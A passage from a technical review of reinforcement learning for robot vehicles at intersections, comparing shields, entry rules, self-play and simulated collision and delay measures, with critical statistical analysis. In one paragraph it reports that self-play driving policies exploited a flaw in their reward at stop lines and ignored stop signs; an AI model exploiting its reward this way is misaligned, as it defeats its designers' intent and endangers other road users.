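Filtering was only part of the reason for the faster learning. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that starting from safe states also significantly improved convergence, which is one of the differences Hamilton and colleagues warned about. The closest equivalent in traffic is restarting a jammed simulation, which does not require an entry rule.

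The experiment also supports the concern about large penalties. Without a filter, the drone could earn at most 1 point per step, and training failed to converge when the penalty for breaking a limit was greater than 1. Smaller penalties helped a little, but the best version still broke a limit in 67% of training steps.

### Removing the shield after 1,000 episodes

If an override helps a policy only early in training, it should be possible to remove it later. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, using six grid worlds where the policy could observe only part of its surroundings. The tasks included crossing a maze of traps and reaching an exit without being caught by a faster robot. They trained for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method, and counted the episodes in which the policy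 broke a safety rule. The table gives averages over the six worlds.

| Use of the shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

Policies whose shield was removed still earned more reward than policies that never had one. Carr and colleagues attribute this to the shield's effect on exploration. In the maze, a policy that moved at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps. With the shield, it couldn't crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps. The learning algorithm therefore had successful examples from the start, which the policy could build on after the shield was removed.

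Phasing the shield out worked much better than switching it off. The shield acted with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0, so the policy began to experience the consequences of its unsafe choices while the shield still blocked most of them. This is an alternative to the correction penalties that made the drone policies less dependent on their filter. There were still five violations, so a car company could hardly remove a collision check on that basis. The result is more useful for removing a cautious entry rule that causes delays, if a less restrictive check replaces it.

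Two other results show when a shield helps less. In the world with the faster robot, the shield raised a random policy's chance of reaching the exit from about 1% to 8%, but the trained policy improved only slightly. The shield rarely blocked an action there, and the collisions it prevented were already unlikely. When Carr and colleagues let the policy observe the whole grid, REINFORCE quickly found the best policy in all six worlds, even without a shield. The shield seems to have helped most by making up for missing information and rare rewards.

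A robot vehicle at an intersection can see most nearby vehicles, but it can't tell what their drivers intend, and queue estimates get worse as the share of robot vehicles falls. In the grid worlds, a state estimator also sped up learning, though less than the shield did. Better sensing or communication might therefore replace some of an entry rule's contribution to learning.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026) report two newer experiments in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO five times without a shield in each of two grid worlds, and trained a version of PPO that accepts action masks five times at each shield setting.

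In the first world, the policy had to cross slippery tiles beside lava. With shields that allowed a risk of 1% or 0.1%, it earned high rewards early in training. Without a shield, it also learned to reach the goal reasonably often but kept falling into the lava. In the second world, another character patrolled the grid and tried to catch the learner. The shielded policy quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture reliably and its reward stayed low.

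The same kind of mechanism therefore helped learning in the first task but was necessary for it in the second, at least for the length of training tested. The second task is more like traffic because the danger moves. But the patrolling character followed a fixed route and wasn't learning, whereas several robot vehicles may change their behaviour at the same time.

The software also generated the shield's model directly from the game's code, so the model matched the simulated world exactly. Nobody can build an exact model of human drivers this way. The software has to list every possible state, which limits it to small problems.

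### Robot vehicles that learned without an entry rule

*Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections* (Yan and Wu, 2021) provides the clearest evidence that vehicles can learn to take turns without a conflict resolution mechanism. Like Wang and colleagues, Yan and Wu used the simulator SUMO and modelled human drivers with the Intelligent Driver Model. Their robot vehicles could accelerate, hold their speed or brake, and no rule set which vehicle entered first.

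Each road at the intersections had one lane per direction, and all traffic went straight. Most experiments used a pair of intersections where a northbound or southbound stream crossed an eastbound or westbound one. All the robot vehicles shared a reward of 1 point for each vehicle that left the network, minus 5 points for each collision.

When robot vehicles made up a third of the traffic, the pair of intersections handled almost as many vehicles as with the best traffic-light timings Yan and Wu could find for each level of demand. Those lights were harder to match because they had no yellow or red clearance time. The robot vehicles learned to work like a traffic signal, letting through a group from one road and then a group from the other, with larger groups from the busier road. The reward did not specify this grouping or alternation. The same policy also outperformed the comparison methods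 on a grid of nine intersections without further training.

More robot vehicles did not always help. At the pair of intersections, traffic flowed less well when half or all of the vehicles were robots. Yan and Wu suggest that coordinating up to about 30 learning vehicles was too hard to optimise. But at an intersection with traffic from all four directions, a 50% share of robot vehicles worked much better than 33%. In Colorado Springs, where the entry rule was active, three of the four training intersections had their shortest waits with 100% robot vehicles. The rule may have made it easier to train that many vehicles together, although the intersections and algorithms also differed.

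Yan and Wu updated the policy up to 200 times, using 640 simulated runs for each update. Each run lasted 2,000 steps of half a second, so 200 updates cover about four years of simulated traffic. When robot vehicles made up a third of traffic, up to ten were on the road at once, which amounts to roughly 2 billion individual decisions over the full training.

### Learning from billions of steps of self-play

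Recent driving research uses still more simulated experience. In self-play, one policy controls many road users and trains against copies of itself. *TerraZero* (2026) describes a driving simulator for self-play and explains that the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves, so the task gets harder without anyone designing new lessons.

The best-known example is Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues introduced in 2025. It trained a single policy for cars, pedestrians and cyclists in many simulations at once, according to *SHRED* (2026). According to *SPACeR* (2025), Gigaflow showed that large-scale self-play can produce robust driving policies. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that this approach needs billions of steps to reach human-level performance or better. At ten steps a second, a billion steps is a little over three years of driving.

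*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) examines what such a policy learns about intersections. The researchers built on Gigaflow's ideas and trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, without data from human drivers. In specially constructed tests, the policies negotiated intersections without collisions and almost always turned from the correct lane. This is good evidence that policies can learn who should go first without a fixed rule.

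The policies also ignored stop signs, exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic-light stop lines and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. These are likely reasons why they performed less well than Gigaflow on two standard benchmarks, according to the study. Self-play naturally leads to reliance on cooperation. Pushing into a gap saves time and is safe if every other car is a copy that will brake when necessary, but a human driver may not brake.

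More self-play of the same kind may not fix this, because it contains no human drivers. *SPACeR* warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. It proposes rewarding the policy for behaving as a model of human driving predicts. An entry rule based on real priority laws would address part of this problem more directly, since the car would at least stop at stop signs. A mechanism can therefore be worth keeping even when the policy could learn to take turns without it.

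### When learning needs a mechanism

The most useful comparison is between Colorado Springs and the simpler intersections, because both experiments trained robot vehicles among simulated human drivers in the same simulator.

| | Colorado Springs without the entry rule | Yan and Wu |
|---|---|---|
| Streams at each intersection | Up to eight, including left turns | Two or four, all going straight |
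| Conflicting pairs of streams | Up to 20 | One or four |
| Reward | Waiting time in the car's own stream, minus 1 for a conflict | Vehicles leaving the whole network, minus 5 for a collision |
| Result | No algorithm learned | Traffic flowed nearly as well as possible |

The number of streams affects how often an untrained policy succeeds by luck. Suppose a robot vehicle is waiting at the front of every stream and each one chooses Stop or Go at random. The chance that at least one vehicle enters and none conflict is 50% with two crossing streams, 38% with four streams going straight, and 6% with the eight streams in Colorado Springs. With the entry rule, if the intersection is empty, every combination except all eight vehicles choosing Stop lets a vehicle through without a conflict. Like the shield in the maze, the rule gives the policy successful examples before it has learned anything.

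The two experiments also score giving way differently. In Yan and Wu's, when car A waits so that car B can cross, A shares the point for B leaving the network. In the Colorado Springs experiment, A loses reward for stopping and gets no immediate credit for helping B. The policies there may have failed because of this reward, and a shared reward might have let them learn without the rule.

Jams are another likely factor in learning speed. Yan and Wu collected each batch of experience from hundreds of separate runs at 16 levels of demand, so they could still get useful data if some runs jammed. A single jammed intersection would provide far less useful data. Their simulator also dropped new vehicles that had no room to enter.

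Experience can make up for some of these difficulties, but the amounts differ by a factor of thousands.

| Study | Mechanism during training | Approximate maximum number of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Mokhtari and Wagner | With and without | 340,000 |
| Carr and colleagues | With and without | 500,000 |
| Isele and colleagues | With | 2 million |
| Yan and Wu | Without | 2 billion |

The tasks differ too much for these numbers to measure how much training experience a mechanism saves. They do suggest that whether a mechanism is necessary depends partly on the computing resources available. A group with a fast simulator and a large computing cluster might use an entry rule just to reduce the experience needed for training, while a group with a single desktop computer might be unable to train a policy without one.

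None of these studies varied the layout, the reward and the amount of experience separately. A good first test would be to train at the Colorado Springs intersections without the entry rule, but with a reward shared by all the robot vehicles. If the policy then learned to take turns, that would suggest the original failure was due more to the reward than to the lack of a rule.

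## Collisions, delay and deadlock counted in simulation

Faster learning matters only if the trained vehicles cross intersections safely and without excessive delay. Several simulation studies from 2025 and 2026 measure both, some on the Colorado Springs road network. Their collision counts are much harder to interpret than their waiting times.

### Collisions at 14 intersections

Fan (2025), in *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a network of 14 intersections in SUMO. Traffic lights controlled some intersections, and at the others robot vehicles chose Stop or Go using a policy trained with Rainbow DQN. Fan tested five mixes of the two kinds of control, each in 100 runs of 1,000 simulated seconds. The table gives the percentage of vehicles involved in at least one collision, with 7,897 vehicles in the network.

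| Robot vehicles | 12 robot-controlled intersections | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.48 | 3.14 | 3.14 | 6.89 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 1.15 | 1.95 | 2.16 | 3.39 | 4.43 |
| 60% | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 1.27 | 2.48 | 3.92 |
| 80% | 0.595 | 0.593 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 2.82 |

Fan concludes that robot-controlled intersections are substantially safer than conventional traffic lights, but this depends on the baseline, which the study never defines. *Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* and *Origin-Destination Pattern Effects on Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, by Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), link to the same code as Fan's study and use traffic lights at all 14 intersections as their baseline. If Fan's baseline is the same, the robot vehicles have no intersection to control, so their share of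 the traffic should make little difference to collisions. Yet the baseline collision rate falls from 6.89% to 2.82% as that share rises. Either the baseline is something else, or the robot vehicles differ from the others in some way that affects collisions even at traffic lights.

Fan describes only a penalty for collisions, so it is also unclear whether an entry rule was active. *Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control* assigns priority by queue length and waiting time when vehicles from conflicting directions meet, so the shared code may include such a rule. Fan did not compare results with and without it, so the figures can't show how many collisions a conflict resolution mechanism prevents.

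Some of the differences between mixes are probably due to chance. Fan repeated the experiment with 5,911 vehicles, a quarter fewer, which should have reduced collisions, but the collision rate fell in only 13 of the 20 combinations and rose in the other seven. Fan also replaced all left turns with straight crossings, which removes most of the conflicting pairs of movements. Yet with ten robot-controlled intersections and 80% robot vehicles, the collision rate rose from 0.593% to 1.33%. Averaging over 100 test runs reduces chance variation from traffic but not from training, and Fan does not report how much results vary between training runs. A gap of a few tenths of a percentage point between two mixes is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

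### Hundreds of times more collisions than on real roads

Real crash rates are far lower. Caltrans' *2024 Crash Data on California State Highways* (2026) reports 0.90 crashes per million vehicle miles on urban state highways other than freeways. If these roads had an intersection every half mile and every crash happened at one, the rate would be 0.45 crashes per million vehicles entering an intersection. At that rate, a million trips through all 14 intersections would result in 6.3 crashes, involving about 13 vehicles if each crash involved two.

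The lowest rate in the table above, 0.593%, is 5,930 vehicles per million, about 470 times the police-reported rate. The 2.82% baseline is more than 2,000 times the police-reported rate. Police reports miss many minor crashes, but even if they missed nine in ten, 0.593% would still be about 47 times the real rate.

The simulator's definition of a collision may explain part of the gap. According to SUMO's documentation page *Safety*, the simulator by default records a collision whenever the distance between two vehicles on the same stretch of road falls below a set minimum, normally 2.5 metres, so a car that stops 2 metres behind another can count as having collided. It counts vehicles that overlap inside an intersection only if the researcher switches on an extra check, and never at junctions of the type "unregulated". Fan's description of the experiment doesn't mention these settings. With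 the defaults, the figures would include cars that only got too close and leave out the crossing collisions that a conflict resolution mechanism is supposed to prevent.

The junction type could produce Fan's main trend. If handing an intersection to robot vehicles made it "unregulated", the count would omit collisions inside it, and the total would fall with each intersection converted. Someone could test this by rerunning the code with the extra check on, every junction set to a regulated type, and physical contact as the collision threshold.

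A high collision rate at traffic lights can also indicate a fault in the simulated network. According to SUMO, one cause is yellow phases that are too short, which force hard braking and can lead to rear-end collisions. Fan's rates therefore don't show how often vehicles would crash on a real street. At best, they can be used to rank the settings within this simulation, if the program counts collisions the same way at every intersection.

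### A simple rule against two learned policies

Dong and Guo (2025), in *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections*, used traffic data from Colorado Springs to compare three ways of controlling a single four-way intersection. One was a first-come, first-served rule with no learning. Another was the method of Wang and colleagues, including its entry rule. The third was their own policy, which sets each vehicle's acceleration. A second network uses the vehicle's last ten observations and actions to estimate how likely the approach is to end in a collision. This estimate is part of the reward at every step, so the policy gets feedback about danger long before a crash.

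| Method | Average wait | Collisions per 100 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 199.3 s | 0 |
| Colorado Springs method | 61.6 s | 0.19 |
| Risk prediction | 50.8 s | 0.10 |

This comparison partly fills a gap left by Wang and colleagues, who did not test a rule without a learned policy. The simple rule prevented collisions but made vehicles wait over three minutes on average. The Colorado Springs method cut the wait by 69% but had 1.9 collisions per 1,000 vehicles. It saved about 20 hours of waiting for each additional collision compared with the simple rule, a trade few cities would accept if the crashes were real.

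The collision count also leaves out many close calls. Simulated drivers sometimes brake abruptly and stop inside the intersection to let another vehicle pass. During training, Dong and Guo counted any vehicle that slowed below 0.1 metres per second there as a collision, and the collision rate settled at about 3%. They dropped this definition in the final test, and their policy's rate was 0.10%. Some of the difference comes from experimentation during training, but much of it is probably crashes that a sudden stop prevented.

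The gap between 0.19% and 0.10% would be statistically significant only with at least about 14,000 vehicles per method. The evidence that risk prediction itself prevents collisions is even weaker. In a separate test, removing the risk predictor raised the collision rate from 0.061% to 0.068%. If the test covered 3,000 vehicles, each rate would mean about two collisions.

### What zero collisions can prove

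A result of zero collisions does not mean that the true rate is zero. If each trial has a collision with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *N* trials without a collision is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

After 1,500 trials without a collision, the rate is therefore below 0.2% with 95% confidence. (The earlier stop-sign example gave 0.37% for 1,000 drivers because it used a two-sided interval, which replaces the 3 with 3.7.)

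Dong and Guo base their comparison on 1,500 test rounds. If each round involved only one vehicle, zero collisions under the simple rule would not quite rule out the Colorado Springs method's collision rate of 0.19%. More vehicles per round would strengthen the evidence, but not in proportion, because vehicles in the same queue or jam affect one another. A cautious analyst would therefore treat each run as one trial, in which case 100 runs without a collision show only that fewer than 3% of such runs would contain one.

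Bounding the simulated crash rate at the real-world estimate of 0.45 crashes per million entering vehicles would take about 6.7 million crossings without a collision. At one vehicle per second, that is 77 days of traffic at one intersection. A simulator can easily produce that much traffic, but the bound would apply only to the simulated drivers.

### Who does the waiting

The average wait can be short even when hardly anyone gets through from a side road. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, Islam and Li (2025) measured this starvation at 18 intersections in Colorado Springs as the longest unbroken period during which the average wait on any approach stayed above 60 seconds. They recorded it over the last 500 seconds of each run, so the worst possible score is 500.

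Fixed-time traffic lights scored 500, even though the average wait across the network was only 7.1 seconds. Islam and Li interpret the score as complete gridlock on some approaches. It may also reflect too little green time on one approach, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about well-timed lights.

They then changed the reward of the Colorado Springs method to encourage fairness and caution. One new penalty grows with the differences in queue length between approaches. Another penalizes Go when vehicles on conflicting paths have just entered the intersection, by 0.1 points for one vehicle and 0.5 for five or more. If the built-in safety mechanism overrides Go, the policy loses another point. The policy also receives the danger score for each direction as input. In another version, a coordinator encourages robot vehicles to take routes that have too few of them, with detours of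 up to 20%.

| Longest starvation, in seconds | 40% robot vehicles | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado Springs method | 437 | 270 | 375 |
| New reward | 243 | 229 | 140 |
| New reward and rerouting | 281 | 177 | 70 |

At 90% robot vehicles, the fairer policy also had shorter average waits than the Colorado Springs method, 3.7 seconds against about 5.5. The queue penalty may help because it gives car A a reason to let car B's queue move, which the original reward did not. But the new reward was introduced together with new observations, so it is unclear from the comparison which change mattered most. At 40% robot vehicles, rerouting made starvation worse, probably because sending the few robot vehicles to one intersection left too few at the others.

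Islam and Li also report that, with 90% robot vehicles, the "conflict rate" fell from 20.6% to 2.9%. This is the share of Go decisions that the safety mechanism overrode, not a crash rate. The policy proposed fewer conflicting entries, but the mechanism blocked them in both cases.

Minor roads are especially vulnerable to starvation when their drivers must wait for a natural gap in the traffic. If cars on the main road arrive at random at a rate of *λ* per second and a car on the side road needs a gap of *T* seconds, its average wait is

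$$W = \frac{e^{\lambda T} - 1}{\lambda} - T$$

If a side-road car needs a 5-second gap to enter, its average wait is 3 seconds when main-road cars pass every 6 seconds on average, 17 seconds when they pass every 2 seconds, and 142 seconds when they pass every second. A small increase in main-road traffic can therefore shut the side road almost completely. An entry rule that gives more priority to vehicles that have waited longer prevents this, as long as the priority score gives waiting time enough weight.

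Robot control did not reliably shorten waits across the 14-intersection network either. The best result in *Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control* came with 80% robot vehicles and eight robot-controlled intersections. Compared with traffic lights everywhere, the average wait fell from 6.17 to 5.09 seconds and completed trips per 500 seconds rose from 454 to 493. With 50% robot vehicles, three of the five mixes of robot-controlled and traffic-light intersections had longer average waits than traffic lights everywhere, with the longest averaging 7.92 seconds.

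Fan and colleagues had robot vehicles control only two of the 14 intersections and varied the direction of traffic. Waits were longer than with traffic lights in 28 of the 32 combinations of traffic pattern and penetration rate. For example, when 70% of the traffic ran east–west or west–east, the average wait was 12.7 seconds with traffic lights and between 15.0 and 16.5 seconds with robot vehicles. A policy that does well with one traffic pattern can evidently do worse than traffic lights with another.

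### Abandoned manoeuvres and blocked junctions

A motorway study shows another drawback of preventing collisions. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic*, Yin, Kasmi and Farhi (2026) trained a car to change lanes and join the back of a platoon, a line of automated cars driving close together. They added a safety filter that blocks the lane change if the time to collision with the vehicle ahead or behind in the platoon lane is below 2 seconds. Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to touch if both kept their current speeds.

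The researchers tested the filter with three learning algorithms at four levels of heavy traffic. Collisions fell to 0.0–0.1% of attempts to join the traffic, but the car abandoned 2.8–8.3% of attempts. Some of those would have ended in a collision, while others would have succeeded with dangerously little room.

Yin and colleagues also trained policies with a penalty for risky manoeuvres instead of a filter. With PPO, the best of the three algorithms, these policies joined successfully in more than 97.5% of attempts and collided in less than 1%. With the filter, the success rate was between 94.4% and 96.9%. Per hundred attempts, the filter therefore prevented less than one collision but also as many as three successful joins, which is worthwhile if the collisions are serious.

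A car that abandons a merge can stay in its lane and lose little time, but Car A still has to cross the intersection. Each time the check blocks it, Car A waits longer and holds up the queue behind it. If the check keeps blocking it, the result is deadlock.

Deadlock can also spread from one intersection to the next. Jakob (2026) explains in a reply on SUMO's mailing list that when a queue reaches back into the previous intersection, it blocks the cross traffic there. Four queues around a city block can each be blocked by the next, so that none can move. The entry rule of Wang and colleagues, as they describe it, does not prevent this. It checks for conflicting vehicles inside the intersection but not for free space on the far side, so a car can follow the rule and still get stuck in the middle. Adding a check for free space would prevent this, but cars would wait longer at the entrance.

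SUMO's default settings can hide such deadlocks. If a vehicle at the front of a queue has stood still for more than 300 seconds, SUMO treats it as gridlocked and "teleports" it to a free stretch of road further along its route. An intersection that locks up 200 seconds into a run therefore starts to clear at 500 seconds, although nothing has resolved the conflict. Waiting times and completed trips then look better than they should. Researchers can turn this feature off, or at least report how many vehicles it moved.

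*Teleporting Vehicle* (2021), a discussion on the same mailing list, gives a rule of thumb that teleports are tolerable in a large simulation if they affect less than 0.1% of traffic. By default, the program teleports the rear vehicle after a collision. If Fan used this setting and each collision involved two vehicles, the program would have teleported about 0.3% of the traffic because of collisions alone at the lowest collision rate in the table of Fan's results, and 1.4% in the baseline with 80% robot vehicles.

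### Drivers who always follow the rules

The simulated human drivers in these SUMO studies follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which covers only how a car follows the one ahead. SUMO handles right of way separately, and with the usual settings drivers obey red lights and give way when they should. They don't look at their phones or misjudge an approaching car's speed. They also brake for a robot vehicle that enters at the wrong moment, which can make a poor policy look safe.

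SUMO can simulate worse drivers, who may drive through a light that has just turned red, accept smaller gaps, or ignore vehicles with right of way at a probability the researcher chooses. Real drivers do all of these things, but none of the SUMO studies in this section reports using these settings.

*BAP-SRL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes people who break the rules. In its CARLA simulation, a car crosses an intersection while a cyclist runs a red light. The cyclist may rush across, give way, or hesitate and then speed up. Another car follows only 1 metre behind, and a third drives alongside, so stopping is not obviously safe. If the first car brakes at 4 metres per second squared and the driver behind doesn't react, the two cars collide after about 0.7 seconds.

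This creates a problem for training methods that set a separate limit on each type of collision. The cyclist's limit pushes the policy to brake harder while the tailgater's pushes it to brake less, and the two can cancel out. Lian and colleagues therefore multiply the influence of each limit by a priority between 0 and 1, which rises with the immediate danger and with how hard the limit has been to meet so far. The cyclist's limit also has a permanently higher baseline. If all three limits have been equally hard to meet and there is no immediate danger, typical priorities are 0.50 for the cyclist, 0.18 for the car alongside and 0.12 for the tailgater.

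The resulting policy collided in 9% of test episodes, compared with 16.5% to 46% for six other methods that use safety limits. With 100 test episodes, the 95% confidence interval for the 9% is about 4% to 16%, so its advantage over the next-best method is uncertain. The policy took 16.9 seconds to cross, compared with 14.7 for ordinary PPO, which collided in 44% of episodes. The priorities operate only during training, so nothing checks the finished policy's actions. Since every episode was designed to be dangerous, the 9% does not estimate crash rates in normal traffic, but it shows that trained policies can perform badly when other road users misbehave.

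Simulated drivers also don't learn to exploit a cautious car. Real drivers may notice that a certain kind of vehicle always gives way and stop leaving gaps for it. In the side-road example with a car passing every 2 seconds, a considerate driver might let car A in almost immediately. If nobody does, A waits 17 seconds on average, and waits longer if drivers speed up to close the gaps.

The effect on safety could be tested with the simulator's existing options. Suppose one human driver in 200 ignores a robot vehicle that has priority. In the earlier example with 60% robot vehicles, 48% of encounters pair a robot vehicle with a human driver. If the robot vehicle has priority in half of these, then in about one encounter in 800 the human driver would enter the intersection despite the rule, and only emergency braking could prevent a crash.

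## Tests with physical vehicles

Several research groups have run conflict resolution mechanisms on physical vehicles, usually only a few at a time, and measured braking delays, small satellite positioning errors and message delays. Most traffic simulators assume that brakes respond at once and that every car's position is known exactly.

### Two cars on a test track

Hafner, Cunningham and colleagues (2013), in *Cooperative Collision Avoidance at Intersections*, tested a control system that overrides drivers only when a collision is about to become unavoidable. They used two modified Lexus IS 250 cars at a Toyota test track in Ann Arbor, Michigan. People drove both cars, which exchanged positions and speeds by radio. The system could operate the accelerator and brake but not the steering.

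In 15 trials, the merging car had gone too far to stop, so the supervisor had to accelerate it and brake the other car. In the other 13, the supervisor had to brake the merging car and accelerate the other one. None of the 28 trials ended in a collision. Hafner and colleagues do not count overrides separately, but both scenarios were designed to require one.

The satellite positions were accurate to 0.45 metres and the speed readings to 0.5 metres per second. The longest delay between a measurement in one car and its use in the other was 0.4 seconds. A car at 18 metres per second, the top speed in the tests, travels 7.2 metres in that time. Each message carried the time of its measurement, so the receiving computer could estimate the other car's current position. Even if it assumed constant speed and the other car had just begun braking at 3.1 metres per second squared, the estimate would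 be wrong by only 0.25 metres, much less than if the length of the delay were unknown.

The braking rate of 3.1 came from calibration runs on the same cars. The researchers applied the brakes by computer and waited 0.7 seconds for the response to settle before using the measured deceleration. To allow for slow brakes and late messages, the supervisor predicted the cars' movements 0.8 or 1.2 seconds ahead. In some trials it also allowed for errors in the predicted acceleration.

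The table shows how close the cars came to being in the shared zone at the same time. A margin of 1 metre means one car was still at least 1 metre short of the zone when the other left it.

| Prediction | Allowance for error | Trials | Smallest margin | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | No | 4 | 0.6 m | 0.9 m |
| 1.2 s | No | 4 | 0.9 m | 3.0 m |
| 0.8 s | Yes | 6 | 0.7 m | 1.7 m |
| 1.2 s | Yes | 14 | 2.0 m | 5.9 m |

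A more cautious supervisor kept wider margins but took over from drivers earlier. Hafner and colleagues report that the cars never reached a state from which a collision was unavoidable. The measurements can't confirm this, because in one trial the cars came within 0.1 metres of such a state, which is less than the error in the satellite positions. The absence of collisions is more certain, because the shared zone was 10 metres long on each path and included room to spare.

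Both cars had to agree before the supervisor acted. A car that predicted a collision sent a message every 10 milliseconds until the other car replied or the attempt timed out. The published procedure includes no override after a time-out, so a lost connection could leave both drivers in control despite a predicted collision.

Other experiments from the same line of research involved vehicles that take no commands. In *Development and experimental validation of a semi-autonomous cooperative active safety system*, Verma and Del Vecchio paired an autonomous vehicle with a human-driven one that could not communicate. In *Experimental testing of a semi-autonomous multi-vehicle collision avoidance algorithm*, Ahn, Rizzi and colleagues ran a supervisor on three radio-controlled cars.

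### One real car among simulated ones

A reservation manager depends on cars arriving at the time they booked. *Bringing Simulation to Life* (Quinlan, Au and colleagues, 2010) tested this with Marvin, a full-size autonomous car. Marvin drove through a real intersection while a simulator ran virtual traffic, sometimes more than 100 cars, through a copy of it. Marvin's satellite position controlled a matching car in the simulation, which the manager treated like any other. Because all the other cars were virtual, Marvin could not hit a real one if it arrived late.

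The simulator's usual safety margins turned out to be far too small.

| Margin | Default | Needed for Marvin |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance around the car | 0.25 m | 1 m |
| Allowance for arriving early or late | 0 s | 2 s |
| Time gap at the edge of the intersection | 0.5 s | 4 s |

At Marvin's top speed of 7.5 metres per second, a 2-second allowance covers 15 metres of road. Marvin rarely accelerated at more than 0.5 metres per second squared, although earlier simulations had assumed 4. At 0.5, it would need 6.3 seconds to cover 10 metres from a standstill, compared with 2.2 seconds at the simulated rate.

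Quinlan and colleagues then gave every simulated car Marvin's margins, speed and acceleration. Average delays rose steeply once traffic exceeded 200 vehicles per hour per lane. The weak acceleration alone increased delays more than any of the larger margins did.

The researchers also improved how cars planned their arrival, because many had been cancelling reservations they could not keep. With this change, reservations still caused less delay than traffic lights or stop signs, but the comparison covered only light traffic, up to about 140 vehicles per hour per lane. The first preprint by Wang and colleagues lists 694 vehicles per hour per lane at intersection I in Colorado Springs.

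Quinlan and colleagues do not report how many times Marvin crossed the intersection. The simulator and Marvin's driving program also ran on a computer inside the car, so the test provides almost no evidence about wireless messages. It is mainly useful for showing that the earlier simulations were too optimistic about how precisely a car can arrive at a scheduled time.

### Driving tests and replayed traffic

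*Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, by Pek and Althoff, reports tests on the road and with recorded data of a check that lets a car follow a plan only if it also has a fail-safe plan. The two kinds of test support different conclusions.

A BMW 7 Series completed 127 driving experiments and stayed safe in all of them. Pek and Althoff describe three in detail, none of which took place at an intersection. One used a foam car in the lane, one a simulated car that cut in and braked, and one a foam pedestrian whose movement was simulated. The check took 13 to 26 milliseconds, and the fail-safe plans allowed up to 0.3 seconds for braking or steering to begin.

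In the test with the foam car, the researchers replaced the normal planner with one that ignored obstacles and swerved at random. The check still stopped the BMW in time. This supports using such a check with a learned policy, since most trained policies should make better proposals than this planner did.

For the other test, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives with a human at the wheel on a 17-kilometre route in and near Munich, then ran the check on the recordings, so it could not affect the car's movement. In the worst of the four drives, it would have intervened in 101 of 6,157 checks.

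| Reason for intervening | Number of checks | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Large uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian entering the road | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the model | 33 | No |
| Failure to compute a plan | 14 | No |
| Vehicle ahead leaving the mapped area | 7 | No |

The most common cause was the lack of right-of-way rules. In one case, as the car turned right, the check allowed for an oncoming car turning left into the same lane, although that driver should have yielded. A safety filter therefore works better with a priority rule, even when it controls only one car.

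The check ran more than four times a second, so the 101 checks came from fewer than 101 separate incidents. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%. The driver had right of way on most of the route, so a car that often entered from side roads might face more interventions.

In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) also tested this approach on critical situations recorded in real traffic. According to the Technical University of Munich's announcement, *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, the evaluation used a virtual model built from data collected on test drives. The automated car carried out only safe plans, even when its planner ignored all other road users.

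Recorded traffic includes odd behaviour that simulated drivers may lack. But if the recorded road users repeat their original movements, they can't react to the car under test, for example by braking for it or taking advantage of its caution.

### Learned policies outside the simulator

None of these tests used a learned policy. The following experiments did, but none of them combined a learned policy with a rule for resolving conflicts between multiple vehicles at a full-size public intersection.

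Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, measured how much a policy's performance drops when it moves from simulation to physical cars. They trained the policy at a simulated intersection on about 4 million samples, and describe no safety filter. They then tested it on a larger map with the intersection, a highway loop and ramps. They did 27 runs of 18 seconds in each of three settings: a simple simulation, a digital twin (a more detailed simulation fitted to data from the real cars) and three physical cars at 1:18 scale.

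| Setting | Collisions between cars per 100 m | Approximate total implied |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | 0.37 | 4 |
| Digital twin | 2.10 | 24 |
| Physical cars | 4.49 | 48 |

The physical cars collided about 12 times as often as those in the simple simulation. Part of this difference may come from an extra control program that the physical cars and the digital twin used to follow the planned path. The digital twin is therefore a better comparison. The physical cars collided twice as often as those in the digital twin, but results varied so much between runs that this difference could be chance.

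Five physical cars collided so often that the researchers limited the main test to three. In the lab, the cars were also outside their lanes for 41 of every 100 metres. Because the policy drove so poorly, its collision rates don't predict how often a better policy would crash, but they show that a low collision rate in a simple simulator may not carry over to physical cars.

In *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) added a safety filter to learned policies on 1:10-scale cars. They also trained some policies with delayed messages. They tested the cars on a three-lane and a two-lane miniature highway, with up to two obstacles.

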